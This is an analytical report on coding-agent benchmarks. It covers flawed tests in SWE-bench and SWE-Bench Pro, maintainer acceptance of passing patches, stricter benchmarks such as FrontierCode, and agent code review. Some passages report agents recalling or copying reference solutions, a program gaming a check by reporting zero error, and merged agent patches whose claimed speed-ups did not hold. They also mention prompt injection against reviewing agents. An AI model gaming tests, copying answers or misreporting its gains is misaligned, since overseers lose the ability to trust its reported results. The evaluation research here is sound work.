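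The measured error rate probably depends most on what counts as wrong. Wang and colleagues found that 7.8% of 877 patches failed a developer's test, while 29.6% behaved differently from the reference patch. The rate also depends on how much effort goes into finding errors. UTBoost and SWE-ABS both added generated tests, and on the same patches one set rejected about twenty times as many as the other.

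The agent being tested seems to make less difference. SWE-ABS also graded 29 models that worked only through a command line. The strengthened tests rejected 21% to 25% of the passing patches from the five highest-scoring models and 25% to 30% from the five lowest-scoring. A pass from a weak model is therefore somewhat less trustworthy, as expected from the arithmetic in the previous section. But the gap is small, and the weakest models had only 40 to 105 passing patches each.

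Expert review can't always settle whether a patch is correct. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which 35 professional developers judged 189 automatically generated patches, with five developers per patch. All five agreed on 118 of the patches (62%). The developers did not maintain the projects, and maintainers might agree more often, but some of the disagreement surely comes from requirements that were never settled.

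Wu and colleagues decline to combine the published rates into one number, because the studies examined different patches and defined "wrong" differently. They also point out that adding tests to a fixed set of patches can lower the score but not raise it. Even an arbitrary test, such as one that requires 42 characters, makes a benchmark look more rigorous. Judging whether a stricter test suite is better also requires counting the correct patches it rejects.

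## How often do the tests reject correct work?

Correct patches that tests reject are harder to count than wrong patches that tests accept. A single counterexample can show that a passing patch is wrong, but to show that a failing patch is right, somebody has to argue from the issue text. The best estimates suggest that about one in five SWE-bench Verified tasks has a test that a correct patch can fail. The share was probably higher in SWE-Bench Pro until its makers repaired the benchmark.

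### Why one developer's tests make a poor standard

The developer who fixed the issue wrote the hidden tests to confirm one particular change, already knowing the new functions' names and the new warning's wording. This does no harm inside the project, where the tests run only on that developer's code, but a benchmark uses the same tests to grade agents that have seen only the issue. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, adds that issues and pull requests grow out of long discussions between people, so the description, the code and the tests often don't match.

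SWE-bench's automatic screening checks that the reference patch passes the tests, so it can't detect tests that reject other correct solutions.

*Arctic-SWE* (2026) gives an example from waagent, a program for Linux machines in Microsoft's cloud. A user reported that the help text left out an option, `-show-configuration`. The developer who fixed this also changed the function `usage()` to return the help text as a string, and the test checks that string. A patch that only adds the missing option to the printed text does what the user asked but scores zero.

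### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI picked the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had flaws serious enough to make them extremely hard or impossible to solve. In 49 tasks (35.5%) the tests enforced implementation details, and in 26 (18.8%) they checked functions that the issue text never asked for. The other 7 had assorted problems. All 82 had passed the 2024 review, which looked for this kind of flaw.

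The task pylint-4551 shows how a test can depend on an implementation detail. Pylint is a tool for checking Python code, and it comes with a program, pyreverse, that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user wanted the diagrams to include type hints, the notes in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The hidden tests include this line:

```python
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
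```

The original developer wrote `get_annotation` as part of the fix, and the issue doesn't mention it. If an agent does the same job in a function with a different name, Python stops at this line with an import error and runs none of the tests in the file. The patch then fails even if it produces the correct diagrams.

In sympy-18199, the tests cover more than the task description does. SymPy's function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for whole numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user pointed out that `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` missed x = 0, which is a solution because 0⁵ and 17 × 17 are both divisible by 17.

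The agent sees only that description, which comes from one issue. But the original pull request resolved three issues with `nthroot_mod` and also extended the function to values of p that are not prime. The hidden tests cover all three issues. OpenAI found that models often fixed the missing root correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

### From 138 tasks to the whole benchmark

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks in OpenAI's sample, not to all 500 in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI chose these tasks because o3 kept failing them, and unfair tests cause failures, so the sample was bound to contain many unfair tests. If the other 362 tasks were all fine, the share for the whole benchmark would be 82 out of 500, or 16%. This is a minimum, because some of those 362 tasks probably have unfair tests that o3 happened to pass.

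Zhang and colleagues measured how strong this selection effect can be in an audit of the SWE-Gym training tasks. Two AI models looked for tests that a correct fix might fail, wrote such a fix, and ran the tests on it. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected a fix the models considered reasonable. In a sample of 512 tasks, this flaw affected 74% of the tasks that a small model never solved in eight attempts and 20% of those it sometimes solved.

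Whether a fix is reasonable is a judgment. Two of the paper's authors checked 45 of the disputed details, and both agreed with the AI models on 33 of them. But Zhang and colleagues also tested the effect of adding the missing requirement to some task descriptions, and the small model then passed about two more attempts out of eight on average. On tasks they left unchanged, a second measurement showed no change. SWE-Gym was screened much more coarsely than SWE-bench Verified, so the 55% figure shouldn't carry over to SWE-bench Verified.

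*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) estimates how many of the 500 tasks have tests that could reject a reasonable correct fix. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol read each issue and its fail-to-pass tests, and judged whether every such fix would pass. A task counted as flawed only if both models objected. By this standard, 117 tasks (23%) were flawed, as were 258 of the 731 public SWE-Bench Pro tasks (35%). On tasks where earlier evidence had settled whether the tests were fair, the pair flagged 89% of the unfair tasks and 4% of the fair ones. Correcting for these error rates would barely change the 23%, but the rates come from clear cases, and the pair may do worse on borderline ones.

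Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude loosen the disputed tests and reran 2,186 failed patches from the 30 highest-scoring agents on the leaderboard. Of these, 1,331 (61%) passed. In one task, pylint-4661, a user asked for pylint to follow a standard for where programs store their data, and named the folder that the standard prescribes. The original test requires a different folder, meant for temporary files. All 30 agents failed that test but passed Claude's version, which accepted other sensible locations.

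Some of the 1,331 patches are surely wrong, because loosening any test lets more bad work through. When Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen tests that neither model had objected to, 29% of the failed patches passed, and most of the newly passing patches they inspected had missed a related case. The 61% figure is therefore an upper bound. The 30 agents failed 3,838 times in total, so rejections of correct work on the flagged tasks could account for up to 35% of their failures.

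If all 1,331 patches were correct, the median agent would gain 45 tasks, or 9 percentage points. SWE-ABS's strengthened tests lowered the scores of much the same group of agents by an average of 14.6 points, so the errors from wrongly rejecting and wrongly accepting patches partly cancel in the published scores.

### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has more detailed task descriptions. Five months later it withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI reviewed those in two ways. In one review, AI agents that could read the project's code and run its tests investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In the other, five engineers examined each task, and the count was 249 (34.1%).

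OpenAI sorted the flaws into four kinds:

- Overly strict tests enforce details that the description leaves open, as in pylint-4551.
- Underspecified descriptions leave out something that the tests check and that nobody could reasonably infer, as in sympy-18199.
- Misleading descriptions point to the wrong behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions a task whose description called for one space where the hidden test expected two.
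- Low-coverage tests check too little of what the task asks for, so an incomplete patch can pass.

Only low-coverage tests lead to false acceptances, and the reviews differed most on this problem. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent-assisted review. OpenAI attributes the difference to the agent-assisted review being more conservative. The engineers marked more tasks as broken and more often saw several problems in the same task.

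A failure is probably also easier to investigate than a missing test, because it produces an error message that shows which detail made the patch fail. The first filter relied partly on failed attempts, and lax tests produce few of those, so even 9.4% may be too low.

The benchmark's makers have since gone through all the tasks themselves, and in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) they repaired 391 and discarded 89. The most common defects were in the grading software or its setup, and 141 tasks had tests with requirements that the task description didn't state. One of these tasks involved listing the applications on a Mac. If the program couldn't read an application's name, it was supposed to use the name of its folder. Agents reported "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". No agent had solved this task before Dan and colleagues added the missing rule to the description.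 All five agents they tried afterwards solved it.

For each rewritten description, an engineer who had not seen the reference patch had to write a solution that passed the hidden tests. Claude Opus 5 now passes 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. This suggests that flaws in the benchmark caused most of strong models' remaining failures on the old version, although some models may have seen the published fixes in training.

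### Checks written from scratch

OpenAI now wants benchmarks that experienced developers write for the purpose, but those can be unfair too. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) contains 23 tasks in which agents had to get old scientific software running again, or rebuild engineering and business programs from public specifications. Liu and colleagues wrote hidden checks for most of the tasks and used the projects' existing tests for three. They found 28 defects in their checks while building and auditing the benchmark, of which 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted wrong work. They had initially blamed the model in 27 of the 28 cases.

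Solving each case with the method that the task prescribed revealed some of the defects. Four of the error limits were too tight for that method to meet. Other defects were found when separate models agreed with each other but not with the reference answer. For instance, three models produced identical foreign-currency figures, and the reference turned out to use a scale factor that the specification never defined. Such agreement is only a clue, since in another case four models gave the same answer but the reference value was right.

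The worse of the two false acceptances was in a fluid-simulation task. A 134-line program got full marks without simulating anything. It filled in formulas printed in the task description and reported its own error as zero, and the check used that figure instead of calculating the error.

False rejections are easier to notice than false acceptances, so the count of 24 to 2 doesn't mean they are twelve times as common. The researchers look into it when good work unexpectedly fails a check, but have little reason to look into bad work that passes.

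### Passing an unfair test from memory

Models can pass unfair tests, and knowing the developer's answer makes this much easier. The best model in July passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks, or about 587 of 731. According to the agent-assisted review, roughly 170 of the 731 had overly strict tests or a faulty description. Even if the model passed all of the other 561 tasks, it must have passed at least 26 of those 170. It may have guessed the expected detail, inferred it from the surrounding code, remembered it or looked it up.

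In its February audit, OpenAI found clear signs that GPT-5.2 was relying on memory. The model solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, requires a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentions such a parameter, "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", and Django did introduce it in version 4.1.

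OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task. GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each reproduced the reference patch or exact wording from the description for some tasks. For the Django login fix, the prompt to GPT-5.2 mentioned only a missing username, but its answer also included the reference patch's condition for a missing password. These selected examples show that each model had seen some of the answers, but not how many.

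Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure how many tasks models already had knowledge of. They gave models a task's identifier and a little of the issue, but no code, and had experts check the responses for specific knowledge that wasn't in the prompt. Every model tested showed such knowledge for more than 65% of the tasks, and showed knowledge of the contents of the reference patch or the tests for more than 18%. The 65% figure includes cases where a model only named the right file or function, which someone who knows Django well might guess.

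Chen and colleagues also disguised the projects by renaming, reordering and rewriting code without changing what it does. Pass rates on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. They didn't fall on tasks newer than the models, so the disguise itself doesn't seem to make tasks harder. The models may have done better on the undisguised code partly because they were generally familiar with these projects, which also helps in real work.

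According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened its SWE-bench results for Claude Opus 4.7 for signs of memorisation and excluded the flagged problems from its headline scores.

Agents have also looked up answers while working. The original SWE-Bench Pro setup let agents read the project's later history, including the fix, and some evaluations also allowed internet access. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, links to a collection of runs in which agents exploited this access. According to VentureBeat, the company Datacurve found copied answers in more than 12% of the Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 runs it reviewed. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 for this reason.

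A model that copies a solution may still have been able to solve the task without it. Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, the model still passed 237 of those tasks and failed the other 114.

A model that works out a correct fix from the issue may well fail an unfair test, while one that remembers or copies the developer's fix passes. Scores on tasks with unfair tests therefore partly measure how much of the answers a model has seen.

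### Why METR found so few

A small sample from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests instead that SWE-bench Verified's tests rarely reject correct work. As part of a study of which patches maintainers would merge, METR had maintainers look at 31 patches that had failed the tests. The patches covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of them. Epoch AI likewise judged in 2025 that the benchmark had a relatively low error rate.

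METR did not choose the 31 patches at random, and they come from at most three of the benchmark's twelve projects. Even in a random sample, 1 case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. The maintainers also applied a stricter standard than correctness, and they turned down about a third of the human-written patches that their projects had merged. If they turned down a correct patch for its style, it would not have counted as a false rejection.

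METR and the auditors also counted different things. The audits counted tasks with a test that some correct patch would fail, while METR counted failed patches that were acceptable. METR's number depends heavily on how good the agent is. Suppose 100 of 500 tasks have unfair tests, which reject 70% of the correct patches for those tasks, and all other test results are correct.

| | Agent that is right on 40% of tasks | Agent that is right on 90% of tasks |
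|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches | 300 | 50 |
| Correct patches that the tests reject | 28 | 63 |
| Correct patches as a share of all failures | 9% | 56% |

The tests are identical in both columns. The weaker agent fails mostly because of its own mistakes, so a sample of its failures will contain few correct patches. METR's study included several models that made many ordinary mistakes, going back to Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024. OpenAI looked only at tasks that a fairly strong model had failed repeatedly, and unfair tests are much more common among those tasks.

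In this example, an agent that was right every time would score only 86%, unless it already knew what the tests were looking for.

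## Would maintainers accept work that passes?

Maintainers often wouldn't accept work that passes. When METR had maintainers review AI-written patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, they accepted a little under 40%. In the same review, they accepted 68% of a set of human patches that their projects had already merged. Some of the rejected AI patches were wrong, while others worked but were badly written or didn't follow the project's conventions.

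Maintainer acceptance is a higher standard than passing the tests, but it isn't a complete win condition either. Maintainers sometimes merge changes that don't work as described, and whether they merge a change depends partly on who submitted it.

### METR's maintainer study

METR's March 2026 study covers 95 issues from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers were four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from pytest and one from Sphinx (a documentation generator). They reviewed 296 patches by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. These seem to be 265 patches that had passed the tests and the 31 failing patches behind METR's low estimate of false rejections. In the main analysis, METR counted every patch that failed the tests as unacceptable.

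METR uploaded each patch to a private GitHub copy of the project as it stood when the issue was open. The maintainers either accepted the patch or requested changes, as they would in normal work, and gave their main reason. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written it, although they may have recognised some of the human patches from their own projects. METR also removed leftover debugging files from the AI patches and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which made it easier for the agents to do well.

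METR mixed in 47 human-written reference patches to measure how much reviewers disagree. The maintainers accepted only about 32 of them. On average, they rated the reference patches about 90% ready to merge, so most of the disagreement was probably over finishing touches.

To allow for this, METR divides every acceptance rate by 0.68, which raises the rate for human patches to 100%. On average, the five models passed the tests on roughly 56% of the issues, and maintainers accepted patches for about 21%. Dividing 21% by 0.68 gives 31%, about 25 points below the test score. METR's exact figure for the gap is 24.2 points, or 34.9 without the adjustment.

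The adjustment is reasonable but rough. With only 47 human patches, the true baseline could plausibly be between about 55% and 81%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. Across that range, the gap would still be about 18 to 30 points. It also appears in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so we can't tell whether the project or the reviewer was unusually strict.

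#### Why maintainers turned patches down

Maintainers could choose from three main reasons for rejecting a patch. It might not fix the issue properly, it might break other code, or its quality might be too low, for example because it was long-winded or didn't follow the project's standards. The first two mostly involve faulty patches that the tests wrongly accepted. Stricter tests try to catch these, but adding tests would do little about low quality.

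The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches also failed to fix the issue properly. Claude Opus 4 barely improved on the acceptance rate, but many attempts that would previously have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 did considerably worse on quality than Anthropic's models, even though it passed the tests about as often as Opus 4.

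From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, the test score rose and the work probably got better, but maintainers would have merged hardly any more of it.

#### From 50 minutes to 8

METR often describes a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. It measures task length by how long a person would take. To estimate the horizon, METR fits a curve relating task length to the chance of success and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The same patches give two very different sets of horizons, depending on who judges success.

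| Model | Horizon by the tests | Horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

A gap of 24 points becomes a sixfold or larger difference in time horizon for the later models because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Lowering the success curve a little therefore moves the point where it crosses 50% a long way. But the individual figures are shaky because SWE-bench records task length only in broad bands, such as 15 minutes to an hour, and METR had to extrapolate beyond most of the data. The evidence that the tests overstate the horizon is much stronger than the evidence for any particular number of minutes.

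#### How far the result carries

Each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human developer normally makes the requested changes and resubmits. Many of the rejected patches might have needed only one more round of changes. METR thinks better prompting would fix many of the quality problems, and doesn't take the gap as proof that the models couldn't meet the standard. The maintainers also worked without the automated tests and style checks that usually run on a pull request, so they may have missed some faults and complained about others that an agent would have fixed after an automated warning.

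The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and METR's trend is too weak to show whether the gap has closed since then. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that led the field at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the trend went the other way.

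METR had tried something similar in August 2025, on 18 tasks with one model. Its own staff reviewed the patches, knowing their source and without human patches as a baseline. The March study is better in all these respects, but its tasks are much smaller. The human patches changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in August. We therefore can't compare the two results to see whether agents improved. We also can't assume that the 24-point gap would stay the same on larger changes, where an agent has many more design decisions to get wrong.

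### SWE Atlas, where agents tidy code

Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, for example by replacing three copies of the same function with one shared version. It is hard to check with tests because the program should behave the same afterwards. A test can confirm that nothing broke and that a newly requested function exists, but it usually can't detect that the three old copies are still there.

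*SWE Atlas*, from the data company Scale AI, includes 70 refactoring tasks. Each has an average of 18 tests and about 17 written criteria, and a language model decides whether the agent's change meets each criterion. The criteria include removing duplicated code, old definitions and unused imports. Some criteria about documentation are optional. To pass a task, an agent must pass the tests and meet all the required criteria.

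Scale AI compared eight models in the same simple harness. On tests alone, they would all have passed 60% to 80% of the tasks. With the criteria included, they passed 10% to 39%. Claude Opus 4.7 did best in its maker's own harness, Claude Code, where it passed 49%. The models often did the visible part of the job but did not finish the cleanup.

This comparison is cleaner than most because both standards apply to the same work. But the all-or-nothing rule makes the second standard very strict. If an agent had a 95% chance of meeting each of 15 required criteria, independently, it would meet all of them only 46% of the time. An agent can therefore score low even when its work is nearly finished. Engineers hired for the benchmark wrote the criteria and three experts checked them, but these weren't the projects' maintainers.

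The benchmark also has 90 tasks in which the agent writes tests. A program checks that these tests pass on the working code and fail when an empty stand-in replaces the relevant code. Models passed this check only about 10 to 15 points more often than they met the written criteria. The automatic check is more informative here because it shows that the tests can detect at least one serious fault. Most of the problems it misses are unusual cases that the tests don't cover.

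### FrontierCode, where maintainers write the criteria

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, went further and hired maintainers to write down what they would require. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 open-source developers built 150 tasks from 36 projects, spending over 40 hours on each. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro. The agent also gets the project's guidelines on testing and style, as a new contributor would.

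FrontierCode combines several kinds of check:

| Question | How FrontierCode checks it |
|---|---|
| Does the patch solve the problem? | It runs hidden tests. |
| Could a valid solution use a different design? | For complex tasks, a language model first adapts the tests or the code so that they fit together. |
| Does the project still build and work? | It runs the project's own build, style and test commands. |
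| Do the agent's tests detect the problem? | It runs them on the old code, where they must fail. |
| Did the agent change only what it needed to? | It limits which files and how many lines may change, and sometimes has a language model check where the changes fall. |
| Is the code well written? | A language model compares it with the maintainer's criteria. |

Adapting the tests would help with cases like pylint-4551, whose tests depend on one function's name. But the language model could adapt the tests so much that they miss a real fault.

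The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. Failing a blocker would stop the maintainer from merging the patch, for example because it gives a wrong result or changes unrelated files. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on the weights of all the criteria it meets, including non-blockers such as readability. Each model attempts each task five times at each reasoning-length setting, and the published score is the average at its best setting.

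#### The LOG_WARNING task

One task shows how far these criteria can go beyond behaviour. A C++ project printed its warnings from many different places, and the maintainer wanted all of them to go through a new function called `LOG_WARNING()`. Some warnings are several lines long. With the messages shortened, the required form and the one that Claude Opus 4.8 kept producing look like this:

```cpp
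// Required
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";

// Claude Opus 4.8
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

`LOG_WARNING()` currently writes to `std::cerr`, the program's standard channel for error messages. Both versions print the same text, so testing the output can't distinguish them. But if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, the first line of Opus's warning will go to the file and the second will still go to the screen. The maintainer made this a blocker, and Opus scored zero.

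I expect most maintainers would ask for this change, since the point of the task was to have one function handle warnings. It is more debatable whether the patch deserves no credit, since in a real review the problem would take one comment and a minute of work to fix.

#### Scores and what they mean

In the first results, from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* reports 29.3% for Claude Fable 5, compared with the same 13.4% for Opus. The revised version 1.1 gives no credit to runs that looked up the solution online, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

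Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) replaced it in October, with larger changes, more projects and 43% more blockers. The new criteria put more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that an agent could work out from the request and the existing code. If the request describes a bug in one function and a sibling function has the same bug, the agent should fix both.

| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Fall in points |
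|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

OpenAI has since reported that its newer GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on version 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The article doesn't give either model's score.

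Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, but patches that clear every blocker still lose points for weaker style, so it cleared all the blockers in at least 45.5% of its attempts, and probably more. A maintainer wouldn't necessarily reject the other 54.5% of patches. The tasks are also harder than SWE-bench's for reasons unrelated to code quality, so we can't attribute the whole difference between this score and a test-based one to bad style.

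To make the criteria fair, Cognition had each task's author try to pass with deliberately bad work, and also write a valid solution that differed from the reference to see whether it failed. Lu and colleagues report an 81% lower rate of false acceptances than SWE-Bench Pro, though elsewhere they apply the 81% to misclassifications in general. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, but this also stops outsiders from checking the error rates or judging whether a blocker like the one for `LOG_WARNING()` is reasonable.

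The careful checking also found problems in the human work. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition says its reviews often found unusual cases that the merged version handled wrongly. In one task, an automated audit found a security hole in the project's own code.

### What a merge shows about performance fixes

If projects merge flawed human work, they presumably merge flawed AI work as well. Performance fixes are a good place to check because their promised gains in speed or memory use can be measured. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026; not the Qi who re-examined GenProg) collected 1,262 such fixes that six coding agents had submitted to 582 public projects by October 2025. The projects had merged 57% of the fixes on which they had reached a decision.

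The team then reran 30 of the merged fixes, comparing the code before and after each fix on workloads of three sizes. Eighteen delivered the claimed gain. Three made the program faster or lighter, but by less than the pull request had claimed. The other nine made no significant difference or made things worse. Results also varied with the workload. One fix to a Java library replaced a simple search through a list of keys with a more elaborate one. The new search was 4.8 times as fast with 600 keys but 9% slower with four, the number used in the pull request.

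The tests that came with the fixes would rarely have revealed any of this. In 17 of the 28 cases where the tests could run on the old code, they also passed on it. For example, a test from a fix in the collection but outside these 30 required a function to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. The old, supposedly slow code needed about 0.04 milliseconds, so the function could have become 2,000 times slower without failing the test. FrontierCode's rule that an agent's tests must fail on the old code is meant to prevent this problem.

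In 14 of the 30 merged fixes, Qi and colleagues also found a change in behaviour that the pull request didn't mention. Ten of these caused errors or different results in ordinary use. The new search in the Java library failed to find some keys if they had been added in descending order, a bug the project later had to fix. In another project, a faster permission check could deny a user access they were supposed to have.

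These 30 fixes aren't a random sample. Qi and colleagues chose fixes that changed a test and that they could run in isolation, which favours small changes whose benefits easily disappear in practice. So the true share of merged fixes that don't work may be lower than 9 in 30. Still, the result shows that a maintainer's approval doesn't establish that a fix works, particularly when nobody made the measurement needed to judge it.

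#### The same two lines, rejected and merged

Who submits a change also matters. In the crewAI project, Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated text in the prompts sent to a language model. Nobody approved the change, and Devin closed the pull request after eight days without activity. Four weeks later, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved it within seven minutes, and the author merged it seven minutes after that.

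Across all 1,262 fixes, acceptance rose from roughly a third to 70% as the agent built up a record of merged work in the project. Fixes that included tests were accepted about as often as those that didn't (55% and 58%). It may be sensible for a busy maintainer to rely on the agent's record, but that record provides little evidence about the patch under review.

Merge rates also depend on who has permission to merge. In five projects that receive many pull requests from both agents and people, 41% of the agents' pull requests were merged, compared with 80% of the people's. Much of that gap came from people who merged their own work without anyone else's approval. When Qi and colleagues counted only merges by someone other than the author, the rates were 39% for agents and 35% for people. So a merge may mean that a maintainer studied the change, that someone approved it after a quick look,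 or that the author merged it themselves. METR avoids this problem by having someone other than the author review every patch.

### Should people still review every change?

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that independent agents should check most changes and that teams should stop requiring a human reviewer for them. People would still decide on high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code where a named person must take responsibility.

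The case rests partly on how little human review achieves now. Monperrus cites studies at Microsoft in which reviewers mostly commented on style, suggested small improvements or asked what the code was for, and seldom caught deep logic errors. Developers at large companies spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and changes often wait more than a day for a response. An agent can read the entire file, its history and all the tests, test a suspected bug, and propose a fix immediately.

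Monperrus also thinks that the usual compromise, where an agent writes the code and a person must approve it, gives a team the delay of human review without much of its protection. Agents produce large amounts of code that looks right. When that code also passes the tests, a reviewer will be tempted to approve it, and the temptation grows as the queue gets longer.

Maintainers merged several performance fixes that did nothing useful, and reviewers asked for a measurement in only 3% of cases. An agent that reran the code before and after each change would have caught some of the failures. Agent review has also started to spread without much announcement. In crewAI, a group of AI agents used a maintainer's account to comment on 220 of 283 pull requests from agents.

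The evidence that agents would do the whole job better is weaker. Monperrus points to SWE-bench, where the best agents now resolve more than 80% of tasks. But that figure counts patches that pass the tests, and METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of such patches, even after the adjustment for noise. A model that can write a passing patch may not be able to find the faults in someone else's. Monperrus also calls agent reviews deterministic, but the same model can easily give different verdicts on the same patch.

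One objection to agent review is that an agent may approve a faulty change without any sign of doubt. Monperrus proposes requiring several different models to agree and training them to admit uncertainty. This helps as long as the models make different mistakes. A reviewing model from the same family as the model that wrote the code may miss the errors that model tends to make, so Monperrus recommends specialised models for security. Monperrus acknowledges that there is no complete defence against prompt injection, where someone hides instructions to the reviewing agent in the code they submit. This is a serious problem for open-source projects, which accept contributions from strangers.

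Another objection is that somebody has to keep the whole program's design coherent. Monperrus replies that this belongs in design documents and separate architecture reviews, because reviewers of individual changes rarely deal with it. Two of the rejected performance fixes suggest otherwise. In GitButler, a program for managing code changes, GitHub's Copilot agent added a new service to store users' names and email addresses. The maintainer turned it down within 90 minutes because the project already had a way of storing such data. In the other case, Copilot cut the time to load a file from about 170 milliseconds to 13 by postponing part of the work. The maintainer pointed out that every session would need that work anyway.

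The second measurement may well have been accurate, but the change was still pointless. Seeing that took someone who knew how people use the program, and it is hard to imagine a design document that would have ruled the change out in advance. A reviewing agent with access to the whole project might have noticed both problems, since most of the relevant information was in the code. But it would have had to consider whether the change was worth making, which is a different task from looking for bugs.

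The last objection concerns responsibility. A change to what a program records about its users can work perfectly and still violate their privacy. Monperrus would handle such questions when setting requirements and by monitoring the software after release, and would have agents pass doubtful changes to a person. But if an agent doesn't recognise that a change is doubtful, no human sees it before it affects users.

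FrontierCode already uses language models to judge code quality, but only after a maintainer has spent many hours writing and testing the criteria. This fits Monperrus's expectation that developers will spend less time reading code and more time specifying what they want. Ordinary pull requests don't come with such criteria. The GitButler maintainer probably had no written rule against a second store for names and email addresses, and no reason to write such a rule until an agent proposed adding one.

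## Is code that passes secure?

Passing a project's ordinary tests is weak evidence that code is secure. In most benchmarks built from real security flaws, roughly half to four-fifths of the agents' working solutions are vulnerable. These rates are high partly because the benchmarks use tasks where people have already written insecure code, so the rates don't show that agents write less secure code than people do.

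### Why ordinary tests miss security flaws

A functional test checks that one expected input gives the right output. A security requirement forbids a certain result for every possible input, including inputs an attacker designs. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker cause such a result.

Suppose a website lets customers download reports from the folder `/srv/reports`:

```python
def download(name):
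    return open("/srv/reports/" + name, "rb").read()
```

The code returns the right files when the tests request `march.pdf` and `april.pdf`, and it gives an error when a third test requests a missing file. But in a file path, `..` means the folder one level up, so a visitor who requests `../payroll/salaries.csv` gets the company's salaries. A secure version works out where the full path leads and refuses the request if the file is outside `/srv/reports`.

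Both versions behave the same for every customer who requests a report, so more tests of such requests wouldn't reveal the difference between them. An attacker looks for inputs unlike the ones in the tests.

### SusVibes

"Vibe coding" means describing the software you want in plain language and barely reading the code that comes back. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how secure such code is in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, first released in December 2025. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks from 100 Python projects.

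Each task starts from a change in which a project fixed a known vulnerability and added tests for it. Zhao and colleagues go back to the version just before the fix and have an agent delete the whole feature that contained the flaw. Another agent writes a request for the missing feature without mentioning security. The agent under test then has to reimplement the feature, which averages 175 lines in the reference version. The project's existing tests check whether the feature works, and the tests added with the fix check whether it is secure.

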